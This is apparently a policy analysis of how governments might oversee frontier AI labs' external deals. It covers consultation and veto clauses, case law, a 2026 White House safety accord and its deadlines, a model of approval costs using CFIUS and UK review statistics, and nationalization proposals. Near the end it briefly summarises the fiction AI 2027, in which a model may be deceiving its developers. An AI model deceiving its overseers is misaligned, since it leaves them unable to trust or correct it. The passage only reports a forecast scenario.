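The leading case is *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), in which parents challenged a London council's plans to close and merge schools. The judge adopted four requirements that the parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley, had put forward:

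1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must give them adequate time to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these Gunning principles in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014). Haringey, another London council, had asked residents about a cut in help with their council tax. Its leaflet implied that the council had no other way to cover a funding shortfall, although it could have raised taxes, used its reserves or reduced spending elsewhere. The court ruled the consultation unlawful because residents could not respond sensibly without knowing about the alternatives. It did not order the council to consult again, since more than two years had passed.

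These cases would not bind an American court, and in the invented clause a private company consults the government instead of the other way round. Still, their principles are a useful guide to what a judge might take consultation to require. Under them, the lab would have to approach officials while it could still change the deal. It would also have to describe the deal properly, including any realistic alternatives, and show that it had considered the officials' response, though it would not have to do what they wanted.

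The requirements on timing and information are hard to satisfy together. Early in the Gulf negotiation, the lab can still choose another supplier, but it doesn't know the price or where the weights will be. By the time it knows both, it may have promised the supplier exclusivity, and a confidentiality agreement may stop it from showing officials the draft.

The principles also put every duty on the party that consults. An official who ignores the lab's email for a month breaks no rule, and can still complain later that the lab did not allow adequate time. This makes sense in the English cases, where the council has more power than the residents it consults, but when a lab consults the government, the same rules protect the more powerful party.

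A breach would also be hard to remedy. If a lab signed a deal without consulting the government, the government would struggle to prove that it had lost money, so damages might be small. An injunction would be more useful, but officials would have to find out about the deal before the lab signed it.

### Two European vetoes

A veto needs tighter wording than a consultation right because it can stop a deal altogether. On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled on the French and Belgian governments' golden shares (shares with veto rights) in energy companies. It found that both restricted the free movement of capital, since a government veto can deter foreign investors, but accepted that a country may have good reason to protect its energy supply. The court ruled against France but allowed Belgium to keep its veto rights.

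*Commission v France* concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Anyone who wanted to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of its shares or votes first needed a minister's approval. The minister could also oppose the sale of a majority stake in four subsidiaries. The thresholds were clear, so an investor knew when to apply, but the rules did not specify the circumstances in which the minister would approve or refuse. The court held that investors could not tell what rights they had, and that such wide discretion went further than protecting oil supplies required.

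*Commission v Belgium* concerned a pipeline company, SNTC, and a gas company, Distrigaz. The companies had to notify the minister before selling strategic assets such as pipelines, pledging them as security or changing their use. The minister could oppose the plan, and could also overturn certain management decisions that conflicted with national energy policy. The court approved this for several reasons:

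- The companies could act without asking for approval, and the minister had to take the initiative to stop them.
- He had to do so within strict time limits.
- His power covered only certain decisions about strategic assets.
- He could use it only when a decision threatened the aims of energy policy.
- He had to give formal reasons, and a court could review them.

The Belgian government had assured the court that ministers had to give reasons for intervening and that courts could review their decisions, and the Commission did not contradict it. Belgium's standard for intervention was not especially precise either, because a minister could treat many things as a threat to "energy policy". The arrangement survived because the minister's power was limited in so many other ways.

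American law has no equivalent test, but the two judgments give anyone drafting a veto a good checklist. U.S. Steel's charter lists its triggers, like Belgium's rules, but leaves discretion open-ended, like France's. The invented clause would be even worse if someone changed "consult" to "obtain the consent of", because a lab would not know when it had to ask.

### The case for vague terms

Lawyers sometimes leave a term vague on purpose. Albert Choi and George Triantis defended the practice in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), a study of company takeovers. A takeover contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" between signing and completion, which can be months apart, without specifying exactly how bad the change must be.

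The parties could have picked a number instead, such as a 20% fall in profit. Proving such a fall costs little, but the test can give the wrong result, because profit may fall for a harmless reason or the seller may keep it up by cutting research. A vague standard lets a judge look at the whole business, but makes the claim expensive to prove. Choi and Triantis argue that this expense can be useful, because a buyer will usually go to court only if it has good evidence that the business has deteriorated. The seller then has a reason to look after the business and less reason to fear a weak claim.

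Part of this applies to frontier AI. Nobody can list in advance every deal that might prove dangerous, and a lab that knows the exact threshold can structure a contract to stay just below it. A vague duty makes this riskier and spares both sides months of negotiation over cases that may never arise.

But the argument depends on a party losing something when it makes a weak claim, and a government can often avoid that loss. Lutnick never had to prove his claim over Granite City, for example. An official who tells a lab that its hospital contract is "significant" can rely on the lab's fear of an export order or a lost government contract. If the lab disagrees, it has to pay for the lawsuit and reassure its customers while it waits. A vague term then doesn't filter out weak claims, because officials lose almost nothing by making them.

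The government's separate roles add to the problem. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force meets AI companies to discuss whether they are keeping their voluntary safety promises, and the commission can sue the same companies under competition and consumer law, a kind of power that no buyer in a takeover has over the seller.

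Officials do face some checks. They need the labs' help to test models, and a judge may rule against them, as Judge Rita Lin did over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A lab can also exploit vague wording by deciding for itself that nothing it does is significant. But these checks depend on how much each side needs the other at the time, and a small developer with one government customer would have little to bargain with.

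Takeover lawyers normally combine a vague phrase with specific exceptions, such as one for a recession that hurts every company. A consultation clause can also mix broad and exact terms. The list of deals that require consultation should be exact, because a lab has to apply it without help. The subjects officials may comment on can be broad, because a comment doesn't stop a deal.

### The White House accord

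The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026 is an example of loose drafting, although it gives the government no right to be consulted. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

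The one-page text describes four layers of "controls and audits": internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports. None of the layers requires a company to report to the government.

The former CFIUS official who criticised the accord in Homeland Security News Wire objected to its verbs. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The official said any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove such a statement false. A company that hires no auditor may still believe it should hire one. The official preferred "will" or "shall" but found "will" only at the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices, a promise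 they could keep just by holding meetings.

This criticism is right about the main sentence but a little too harsh on the accord as a whole. The accord's closing passage, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. That is a promise, or very close to one, but it has no deadline, so a company that had done nothing after a year could say it was still working on it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also notes that no one announced a way to enforce the promises.

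Journalists described the companies' promises quite differently. Republic World wrote that the accord "mandates" the four layers, while Hindustan Times wrote that companies "should" adopt them or "are expected to". Sanger (2026) reported a promise to place outside experts inside the companies while they develop models, and to let those experts act as whistleblowers. Under the accord, each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", a requirement that a consultant who visited once a year could satisfy. Sanger's version is closer to what Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier in his essay on pacing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also noted that the signatories had not agreed on a common auditor or testing method.

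The Biden administration's pledges of 2023 were also voluntary, but their drafters defined scope and duration more carefully. Where the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" made by the same company. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The scope still left gaps, because "overall more powerful" has no agreed measure and a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking would not have been covered.

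### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026, members of the task force met the signatories and turned parts of the accord into commitments with set dates. The table compares the September wording with the White House statement after that meeting. The statement is quoted from CNA, except for the passage on a roadmap, which is quoted from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

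| Layer | September wording | December undertaking | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust internal controls" | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which controls are strict enough |
| Internal team | "Empower an internal team" | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| Outside review | "Partner with" an auditor or evaluator | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | How independent the auditor must be, and who sees the findings |
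| Board committee | "Independent committee of the board" | "Will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether a company that misses the date has broken its word |

The deadline for hiring auditors is an improvement, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired one. The roadmap requirement is easier to satisfy, because a company can announce a timeline that runs for years. The companies' controls are supposed to monitor models around "critical areas", including cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the full definition of those areas was still unsettled, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting.

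The same account dropped the words "will aim" within a day, reporting that the companies had promised to establish their board committees by 31 January. A company that missed the date could correctly say that it had only promised to try, but it would still look as if it had broken a commitment. The accord remained non-binding after the meeting, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

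### A clause with fewer gaps

Redrafting can remove most of the invented clause's ambiguity without changing its purpose. The version below is still a consultation right. Its figures are only examples, and the contract would name the people or bodies that serve as "the Office" and "the Referee".

> 1. *Triggers.* The Company shall consult the Office before it signs a document that would (a) put the weights of a Covered Model outside the United States or in the possession of a foreign person or entity; (b) buy more than $500 million of computing power abroad; (c) let a foreign government body use a Covered Model before its general release; or (d) record a promise, binding or not, to delay, limit or withhold a Covered Model, if another developer or a foreign government also signs or announces that promise.
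> 2. *Covered Models.* A Covered Model is a model the Company trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a later version of such a model.
> 3. *Exemptions.* The Company need not consult on sales of a generally released model on published terms, renewals on unchanged terms, or up to 14 days' access for someone helping to contain a security flaw.
> 4. *Linked deals.* Agreements with one partner and its affiliates within 12 months count as a single agreement.
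> 5. *Office.* The Office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It collects other agencies' views, and the Company need not consult anyone else under this clause.
> 6. *Deadline.* The Company sends the Office the draft document and a description of the safeguards. The Office then has 15 working days to comment, and may take 10 more if it explains why.
> 7. *Silence.* If the Office does not comment in time, the Company may sign.
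> 8. *Reasons.* The Office gives its comments and reasons in writing, with an unclassified summary of anything secret. The Company replies in writing before it signs. The Company makes the final decision.
> 9. *Review.* If the two sides disagree about whether this clause applies, either may ask the Referee, who rules within 10 working days. Either may then go to court.
> 10. *Expiry.* This clause ends on 31 December 2028 unless both sides renew it in writing.

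Several of these choices need defending. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already knows the models and does not issue export licences, but it is less obviously qualified to judge a data-centre contract, so it must ask other agencies. It is also part of the Commerce Department, so it is not fully separate from the officials who sent Anthropic the June export order. The computing threshold comes from California's 2025 law on frontier AI. It is crude, since a developer can build a dangerous model with less computing power, but a lab can apply it without guessing what officials think. The expiry date, which OpenAI's agreement with California lacks, forces both sides to review the threshold.

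To turn this into a veto, the drafters would have to do more than delete the last sentence of paragraph 8. If they followed the Belgian example, the Office could object only to deals that move model weights, and only on a stated ground, such as a specific risk that a listed country's intelligence service would obtain the weights. A deal would still count as cleared if the Office did not respond, and a court would need the power to cancel an objection.

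### The five cases again

| Case | Word that caused the dispute | Result under the new clause | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million cloud contract in the Gulf | "Significant" | The lab must consult because of the price, and also because of the weights | Whether two suppliers with the same state investor are affiliates |
| Early access for the British institute | "The government" | The lab must consult the Center, and no other agency can claim a separate right | When "general release" happens if the lab releases a model in stages |
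| Subscription for a hospital in Lyon | "Any" | The lab need not consult | Whether a heavily customised contract is still on published terms |
| Summit pledge to withhold risky models | "Commitment" | The lab must consult, even though nobody can enforce the pledge | Whether a general promise to "manage risk" limits a model |
| Pact with a rival on training | "Before" | The lab can talk freely but must consult before it signs | Whether the labs have a pact if they sign nothing |

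The lab can now tell without calling a lawyer whether the clause covers the hospital and the cloud contract. But a foreign institute might wait up to five weeks for access, or seven if the Referee has to rule, which could use up much of the time it has to test a model before release.

The summit pledge is harder to draft for because diplomats often change a text until the night before a summit, and a lab can't wait 15 working days to consult on the final version. The clause could let the lab consult on an early draft and sign a later one if nobody has made a "material" change, but the parties could then dispute which changes are material. Consultation on a public pledge may also raise a free-speech objection, because the lab would have to show officials a statement before making it.

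The requirement to consult on the rival pact applies once a draft exists and before anyone has signed it. This roughly fits the Gunning principle that consultation should happen while proposals are at a formative stage, provided the labs are willing to change their draft. The clause would not cover an unwritten understanding between two chief executives, though competition law could still apply. The Center's silence would not protect the labs under that law.

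### Limits that drafting cannot remove

A precise clause is of little use if officials keep the important part secret, as they have with the June order's threshold for covered models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies met officials at the White House in August to try to end confusion over the rules for frontier models. A month later, advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing those models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A secret annex might work for a lab whose staff have security clearances, but its foreign partners still wouldn't know whether their contract was covered.

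The government also keeps its other powers. American judges will not read a contract as surrendering the government's power to make or apply laws unless the wording is unmistakable. The Supreme Court discussed that rule in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a case about savings banks that had taken over failing competitors after regulators promised them favourable accounting treatment. Congress then changed the rules, which it was free to do, but the government still had to pay for breaking its contracts. A lab could therefore ask for a term requiring compensation if the government broke the clause, provided an agency had the authority and the money to agree to one.

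No court has interpreted a clause like this between a government and a frontier developer. The hardest case would arise if the lab read the Center's written objections, answered them and signed the Gulf contract anyway, as paragraph 8 allows. The Commerce Department could send the lab an export order the next day. The lab could then compare the reasons in the order with the objections officials had put in writing a few weeks earlier.

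## What approval costs developers, partners and governments

A data-centre operator in the Gulf that wants a contract with an American lab must pay engineers and lawyers before it knows whether US officials will allow the deal. Whether the contract is worth pursuing depends partly on how long officials take and how likely they are to refuse.

### A simple model

Suppose the operator gains *b* if the deal closes. It spends *k* before the review starts, loses *c* for each month of a review that lasts *t* months, and faces a probability *q* of refusal. If it cares only about its average result, it goes ahead when

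> (1 − *q*)*b* > *k* + *ct*

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is what the operator loses regardless of what officials decide. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Case | *b* | *k* | *c* | *t* | *q* | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review, likely approval | 100 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 95 | 32 | Go ahead |
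| Slow review, doubtful approval | 100 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 60 | 50 | Go ahead, narrowly |
| The same review with more spent beforehand | 100 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 60 | 70 | Give up |

With these numbers, one more month of delay hurts the operator as much as a three-percentage-point increase in the risk of refusal. Officials could therefore deter a deal by taking long enough to decide, even if they were unlikely to refuse it.

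It also matters whether approval comes before or after the spending. If the operator in the last row could wait for approval before spending its 40, it would spend the money only if the deal was going to close. Its expected gain would be 0.6 × (100 − 40), or 36, which is more than the 30 that ten months of waiting would cost, so it would go ahead after all. Early consultation can save a deal in this way, provided the parties know enough about their plans for officials to give a reliable answer.

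Approval is often conditional, which lowers *b*. In the middle row, conditions that lower *b* by 15 would cut the expected gain to 51, barely above the cost of 50. The lab must also do this calculation for itself, and the deal goes ahead only if both companies choose to proceed. A small partner may also turn down a deal whose expected gain exceeds its cost because it couldn't survive losing *k*.

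The model probably understates the harm from slow reviews in AI, because it holds *b* constant. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had a successor by September. A ten-month review of access to one AI model could take up most of that model's commercial life.

Officials, by contrast, must weigh the harm they prevent by refusing bad deals against the value lost by refusing good ones and the staff and company time that every review takes. Suppose companies propose 100 deals, five of which would each do net harm of 1,000. Officials refuse four of those five, along with six harmless deals worth 100 each.

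The four correct refusals prevent 4,000 of harm, and the six mistakes cost 600. If each review costs the government 2 and takes four months, the 100 reviews cost 200 in staff time and 1,200 in delay. The total cost is then 2,000, half the harm prevented, so the system is well worth having. It would only break even if each harmful deal did 500 of harm instead of 1,000. Halving the review time would save 600, as much as avoiding all six mistakes.

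Nobody knows how much harm approval requirements prevent. A prevented theft of model weights leaves no record, and people who disagree about the dangers of frontier AI will use very different estimates in the same calculation.

### Control over what a contract leaves open

No contract can cover everything that might happen. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built an economic theory of ownership on this point in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They called the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open "residual rights of control", which an asset's owner normally holds.

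A company without such rights may be reluctant to invest. Suppose the Gulf operator expects to earn 55 from spending 40 to fit out a building for one lab's equipment, and couldn't easily use the building for anyone else afterwards. If it expects an official to demand changes costing another 20, it would be left with only 35, less than its initial spending, so it won't build even if the official hasn't demanded anything yet.

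In Grossman and Hart's theory, moving control from one party to another gives the first less reason to invest and the second more, so it makes sense to give control to the party whose investment matters most. The theory doesn't fully apply to a government veto, because the government may be putting no money into the project. But the government can sometimes contribute other things, such as classified information about threats or permission to export chips, and it may contribute more if it can stop a later transfer. A veto can therefore make some deals possible while deterring others. G42, for example, might never have been allowed advanced American chips without accepting controls on them.

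How long an approval lasts also affects investment. A company that clears a CFIUS review is normally safe from another review of the same deal, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change his list of Mythos 5 users at any time. If a partner had a 2% chance of losing access each month, it would have a 62% chance of keeping it for two years and 30% for five. A hospital might still buy a monthly subscription, but a company that needed five years to recover its costs would be unwise to build its product around the model.

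### When needing approval helps a negotiator

A lab can sometimes gain from limits on what it can agree to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot make a concession may do better than one who can, because the other side has to give way or lose the deal.

Suppose a lab would accept 60 for a contract and the operator would pay up to 100. They might settle on 80. But if American officials require the operator to pay at least 90, including the cost of extra security, before they approve the contract, the lab can truthfully say it can't accept 80. The operator then pays 90, since that is better than no deal.

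The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea for diplomacy in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A diplomat has to satisfy both foreign counterparts and the people at home who must ratify the agreement. Strict ratifiers can help the diplomat get better terms, but they also make it more likely that no agreement will satisfy everyone. If the operator's real limit was 85, the officials' demand for 90 would prevent a deal that suited both companies.

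Putnam also distinguished between negotiators who break a promise deliberately and those who can't get it ratified. A lab that needs approval may sincerely intend to keep its promise and still be unable to. Suppose the operator has to pay in advance and gets no refund if officials refuse. With a 40% chance of refusal, the most the operator will pay falls from 100 to 60, which is the least the lab will accept. The lab then gains nothing from its stronger bargaining position.

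The lab gains only if its partner believes the constraint is real. Published limits help, but a lab that cites a private phone call from an official sounds much like it is making an excuse. Officials may also use their leverage to win better terms for the government instead of the lab. Press reports said that US officials waited for Emirati investment in the United States before issuing chip licences for Stargate UAE, which delayed the companies' chips.

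### CFIUS and British figures

Foreign-investment reviews provide the best available figures for *t* and *q*. The American numbers below come from CFIUS, whose latest report covers filings made in 2025. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) provides most of the British numbers, and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) provides the number of unconditional clearances.

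| | United States, 2025 | Britain, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 207 full notices and 140 short declarations | 1,324 notifications |
| In-depth reviews | 114 investigations | 60 "call-ins", including six deals that nobody had notified |
| In-depth reviews ending without conditions | Not listed separately | 44 |
| Clearances with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Deals blocked | 2 | 1 |
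| Withdrawals | 61 notices, of which the parties refiled 51 and abandoned 10 | 4 deals after call-in |
| Median time without an in-depth review | 45 days | 29 working days for a compulsory filing, once accepted |
| Median time with an in-depth review | 91 days in total | From call-in, 47 working days to clear a deal and 97 to issue an order |

In the US, CFIUS investigated 55% of its notices, while the British government called in only 4.4% of the notifications it reviewed. These rates are hard to compare because the two governments see different mixes of deals. Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, so companies tend to file the deals that might cause trouble. They can also use the short declaration for simpler ones. Britain requires notification across 17 sectors, even when the buyer is British, and receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues,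 *It’s that time of the year again*, 2026).

The United States and Britain block few deals. Over ten years, CFIUS received 2,263 notices, and presidents made nine decisions on them. British ministers blocked one deal in the latest year, and A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?* found that fewer than 0.5% of notified deals ended with a final order of any kind.

These averages are misleading for some investors. According to Dechert, buyers linked to China accounted for 2% of British notifications but 30% of call-ins. The national average may therefore be a poor estimate of *q* for an investor from Abu Dhabi or Beijing. Still, many deals that are called in are then cleared. By Mitchell and colleagues' figures, Chinese-linked buyers were involved in about 14 of the 44 unconditional clearances (32%) and in three final orders.

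### Why reviews take longer than the official count

The CFIUS figures leave out days when legal deadlines were paused. The government shutdown paused them for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, but a company waiting to close a deal still had to pay staff and lenders.

Companies also restarted the review period by withdrawing and refiling 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Most withdrew after CFIUS told them that their deal posed a security risk, because they wanted more time to consider the conditions it had set. A deal that goes through two full rounds can take six months without officials missing a deadline. So although Reed Smith's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* shows that the average length of an investigated case fell from 87.5 days to 82.8, companies may not have waited any less.

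The British clock also leaves out part of the wait. It starts only when officials accept a notification as complete, which took a median of 11 working days for compulsory filings, up from seven a year earlier. A&O Shearman notes that the government removed its five-day target for this step the day after publishing the figures. The clock then stops while officials wait for answers to some of their questions. For deals that ended with a final order, the median time after call-in was 69 working days on the official clock but 97 in total.

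The median of 97 days for the last stage, the final order, is almost certainly in working days, which makes it more than 19 weeks. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, its report for 2023–24, uses the odd phrase "calendar working days". Dechert and A&O Shearman both read this as working days, while Travers Smith labels the 97 as calendar days, or about 14 weeks. Two years earlier, this stage took 53 working days. Adding the median times for acceptance, first review and final order gives 137 working days, or a little over six months. Medians don't strictly add up, but this total is a reasonable guide to *t* for a difficult British case.

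A company can't safely avoid the wait by closing early. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) explains that an acquisition is void if it needed British approval and didn't get it, although the government has never fined anyone for failing to file. The government can also call in a deal for review up to five years after closing.

### Conditions that lead to more approvals

Some conditions keep costing money after the deal has closed. The conditions CFIUS lists as adopted in 2025 include duties to notify and consult the government before certain business decisions, and to get its non-objection before moving stored data. Other companies had to set up procedures to approve outside contracts before giving the contractor access to systems or data. A lab that accepted similar terms to get one investment through CFIUS would have to give the government a say in later deals with other parties.

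Britain imposes comparable duties. White & Case cites a requirement to notify the government before certain actions as an example. A&O Shearman describes an order that banned a maker of fire safety devices from developing internet-connected devices, and from marketing them with partners incorporated outside a list of approved countries. An equivalent order for an AI company would limit the countries where it could look for a cloud partner.

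In the model, these duties lower *b* for the original deal and add a new *q* and *t* to each later one. Counting conditional approvals gives a light reporting duty the same weight as a permanent veto over partners.

### Refusals that nobody counts

The United States prohibited two deals in 2025. Companies abandoned seven others after CFIUS either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions they would not accept, and three more for commercial reasons. The 207 notices cover only about 170 separate deals, because companies refiled 37 notices during the year. The two prohibitions amount to 1% of all notices, but counting the seven abandoned deals as refusals too, and each deal only once, gives a failure rate of roughly 5%.

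Deals that nobody proposed are harder to count, so a strict government can have a low refusal rate. Imagine 100 possible deals, each with an expected value of 100 if approved and costs of 50 whether or not it is approved. Eighty have a 2% chance of refusal and twenty have a 60% chance. Companies won't file the risky twenty, because a 40% chance of getting 100 is worth only 40, which is less than the costs. Officials then refuse one or two of the 80 deals filed, but they would have refused about 14 if companies had filed all 100.

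In *U.S. National Security and De-globalization* (2023), David Godsell, Ugur Lel and Darius Miller found that foreign takeovers of American companies in security-sensitive industries became less common after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007. The decline isn't all loss, because some of the missing buyers may have been ones Congress wanted to keep out. Others may have worked with the company in another way, perhaps by giving up a board seat or buying a licence instead of shares.

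Officials also look for deals that companies chose not to file. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. These figures provide some information about investors who risked closing without clearance, but they don't count those who decided not to invest.

### Golden shares and company value

A golden share might lower a company's value by blocking a takeover at a good price. Jaguar's shareholders could accept Ford's offer only after the British government gave up its golden share. A golden share might also raise a company's value, if investors think a government with a stake in the company will treat it better.

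In *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009), Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio studied former state companies in developed countries. They counted a government as keeping control if it had a large shareholding or special powers such as a golden share. By that measure, governments still controlled 62.4% of the companies at the end of 2000. Bortolotti and Faccio had expected the market to value those companies less than the others, but found no sign that it did.

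This is useful evidence against the idea that any government veto ruins a company, but weaker evidence that vetoes do no harm. Governments chose which companies to keep control of, and many of those were utilities with steady customers and little need for foreign partners. The study also combined golden shares with large shareholdings, which give the government a financial interest in the company doing well.

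Evidence from China comes closer to the technology sector but is still indirect. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran an experiment with Chinese venture capital and private equity firms and the investors who fund them. Participants rated invented profiles of partners, knowing that the researchers would use their answers to match them with real ones. The average firm disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. Fear of political interference in decisions seems to have been the main reason. If frontier developers feel the same way, the labs with the best alternatives would most resist a government that insists on a special stake.

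Another study of state influence in China, *Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Control Shift in SOEs* (2025), examines how share prices reacted when a reform moved control of state-owned firms from government agencies to the Communist Party. The state controlled these firms before and after the reform, so their share prices can't show what happens when the state first gains a veto over a private firm. *Governance by One Lot Shares* examines a quasi-official investor that held a few shares in listed companies. Its purpose was to protect small shareholders, who might welcome such an investor even if they would object to a security veto.

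The 1% stakes in Chinese internet companies would make a better comparison, but their effect on value is hard to isolate. ByteDance isn't listed, so it has no daily share price. The NZ Herald reported that a state fund bought its stake in an Alibaba unit on 4 January 2023 to tighten control over content on the group's video service and web browser. Three days later Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, announced that Jack Ma would give up control of Ant. A change in Alibaba's share price that month could reflect either event, or the wider easing of China's crackdown on technology firms.

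That crackdown may even have made a state stake attractive. *China's golden tech grab* (2022), an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, considered whether 1% stakes could reduce regulatory risk after the authorities had cut technology companies' market value by more than $1.5 trillion. This is plausible, since an official on the board can warn a company before it breaks an unwritten rule. But the stake would then be valuable mainly as protection from the government that holds it, so an American lab that faced no such threat would gain much less.

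### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The official statistics mostly cover company acquisitions and leave out most model access, compute contracts and public pledges. The White House has not published how many partners it has approved or turned down for early access to frontier models, so nobody can estimate *q* for them.

Even the British figures for AI deals are a poor guide to frontier developers. According to A&O Shearman, AI fell from fourth to sixth among the sectors with the most notifications, although AI deal-making grew quickly. The AI category also includes companies that only use AI. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the government plans to limit it mainly to companies that create or modify AI systems.

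Frontier developers also sign far more outside deals than a privatised utility. If a lab needed approval for 20 deals a year, each with an independent 5% chance of refusal, it would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal a year. A utility that sells a pipeline once a decade would face the same 5% risk only once in that decade. This difference is a reason to limit a veto over AI deals to a short list of triggers, even if studies of older industries find that golden shares do little damage.

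The possible harm may also be harder to undo, which counts in favour of review. Officials can order a buyer to sell a steel mill years later and get back more or less the same mill. But if a foreign partner has copied a model's weights, an order to delete them may come too late, and officials may have no way to check that the partner obeyed it.

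## Proposals for state oversight short of ownership

Because a government may never recover model weights once they are copied, it has good reason to want a say before a lab signs a deal. Researchers, politicians and labs have described several ways to give it one. Some recommend the arrangement they describe and others only predict it, but readers can easily mistake a prediction of state control for a recommendation.

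### Forecasts of growing control

In their 2024 account of soft nationalization, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, expected US officials to add powers one at a time as their security fears grew. They thought a full takeover was unlikely because private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry and officials would worry about slowing it down. They did not advocate any of the measures they described.

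Cheng and Katzke sorted these measures into 13 groups, most of which run from mild to severe. The group on customers comes closest to giving the government a say over labs' external commitments. The mildest measure would require a lab to tell federal agencies who its major customers were. Stricter measures could require approval for significant contracts or partnerships, or allow only certain kinds of foreign customer. The most severe would make a government agency the only distributor of the most advanced models.

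They also described events that might lead officials to move from one step to the next. In their mildest scenario, China and Saudi Arabia hire away American researchers in 2027, and the US government responds by placing permanent liaisons inside the labs. In a harsher scenario, set in 2029, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons leads the government to demand seats on the labs' boards.

The forecast about customers has held up well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence worked much like a whitelist, and it came before any of the forecast scenarios was due. The reasons given for ruling out a full takeover are less secure, since a president who believed that one model could decide a war might care little about cost or legal difficulty. The term is also so broad, covering both an ordinary research contract and a government-appointed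 chief executive, that it is little help in identifying who can stop a particular deal.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, also expects Washington to prefer softer control to a takeover. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he calls softer control "the much more likely pathway." The piece also describes the AI strategist Charles Jennings, who in 2023 urged the United States "to nationalize key parts of AI" and proposed a commission to oversee it.

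Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected something closer to a merger between the labs and the government. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would start a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies. He imagined the labs joining more or less voluntarily. They might stay formally private, in an arrangement he compared to the Pentagon's relationship with contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

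Aschenbrenner recommended a government project as well as predicting one, since he thought that only such a project could keep the technology secure and ahead of China's. He did not list the deals that would need approval, but a list would hardly be necessary, because the state would decide which allies could share the results once the main researchers worked at a secure government site.

In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as fiction by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), a leaked memo reveals that the newest model from a company called OpenBrain may be deceiving its developers. The White House then expands its contract with the company and puts officials on a joint committee with its executives. The committee decides whether to keep using the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they did not endorse many of the choices in the scenario.

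In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional developer OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British AI Security Institute, but it counts only a release to outsiders as deployment. The institute therefore knows nothing about the powerful model that OpenBrain is already using internally.

### Half the shares, or a twentieth

The ownership plans of 2026 were more concrete. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), a Lawfare article, asks which kinds of public ownership redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. A government can get one without the other, since non-voting shares bring it money but no influence, and a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel brings a veto but no money.

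Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make each large AI company pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, giving the government half of its shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Later share issues would trigger further payments. The tax would apply to companies that took in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the equipment inside them or advanced robotics.

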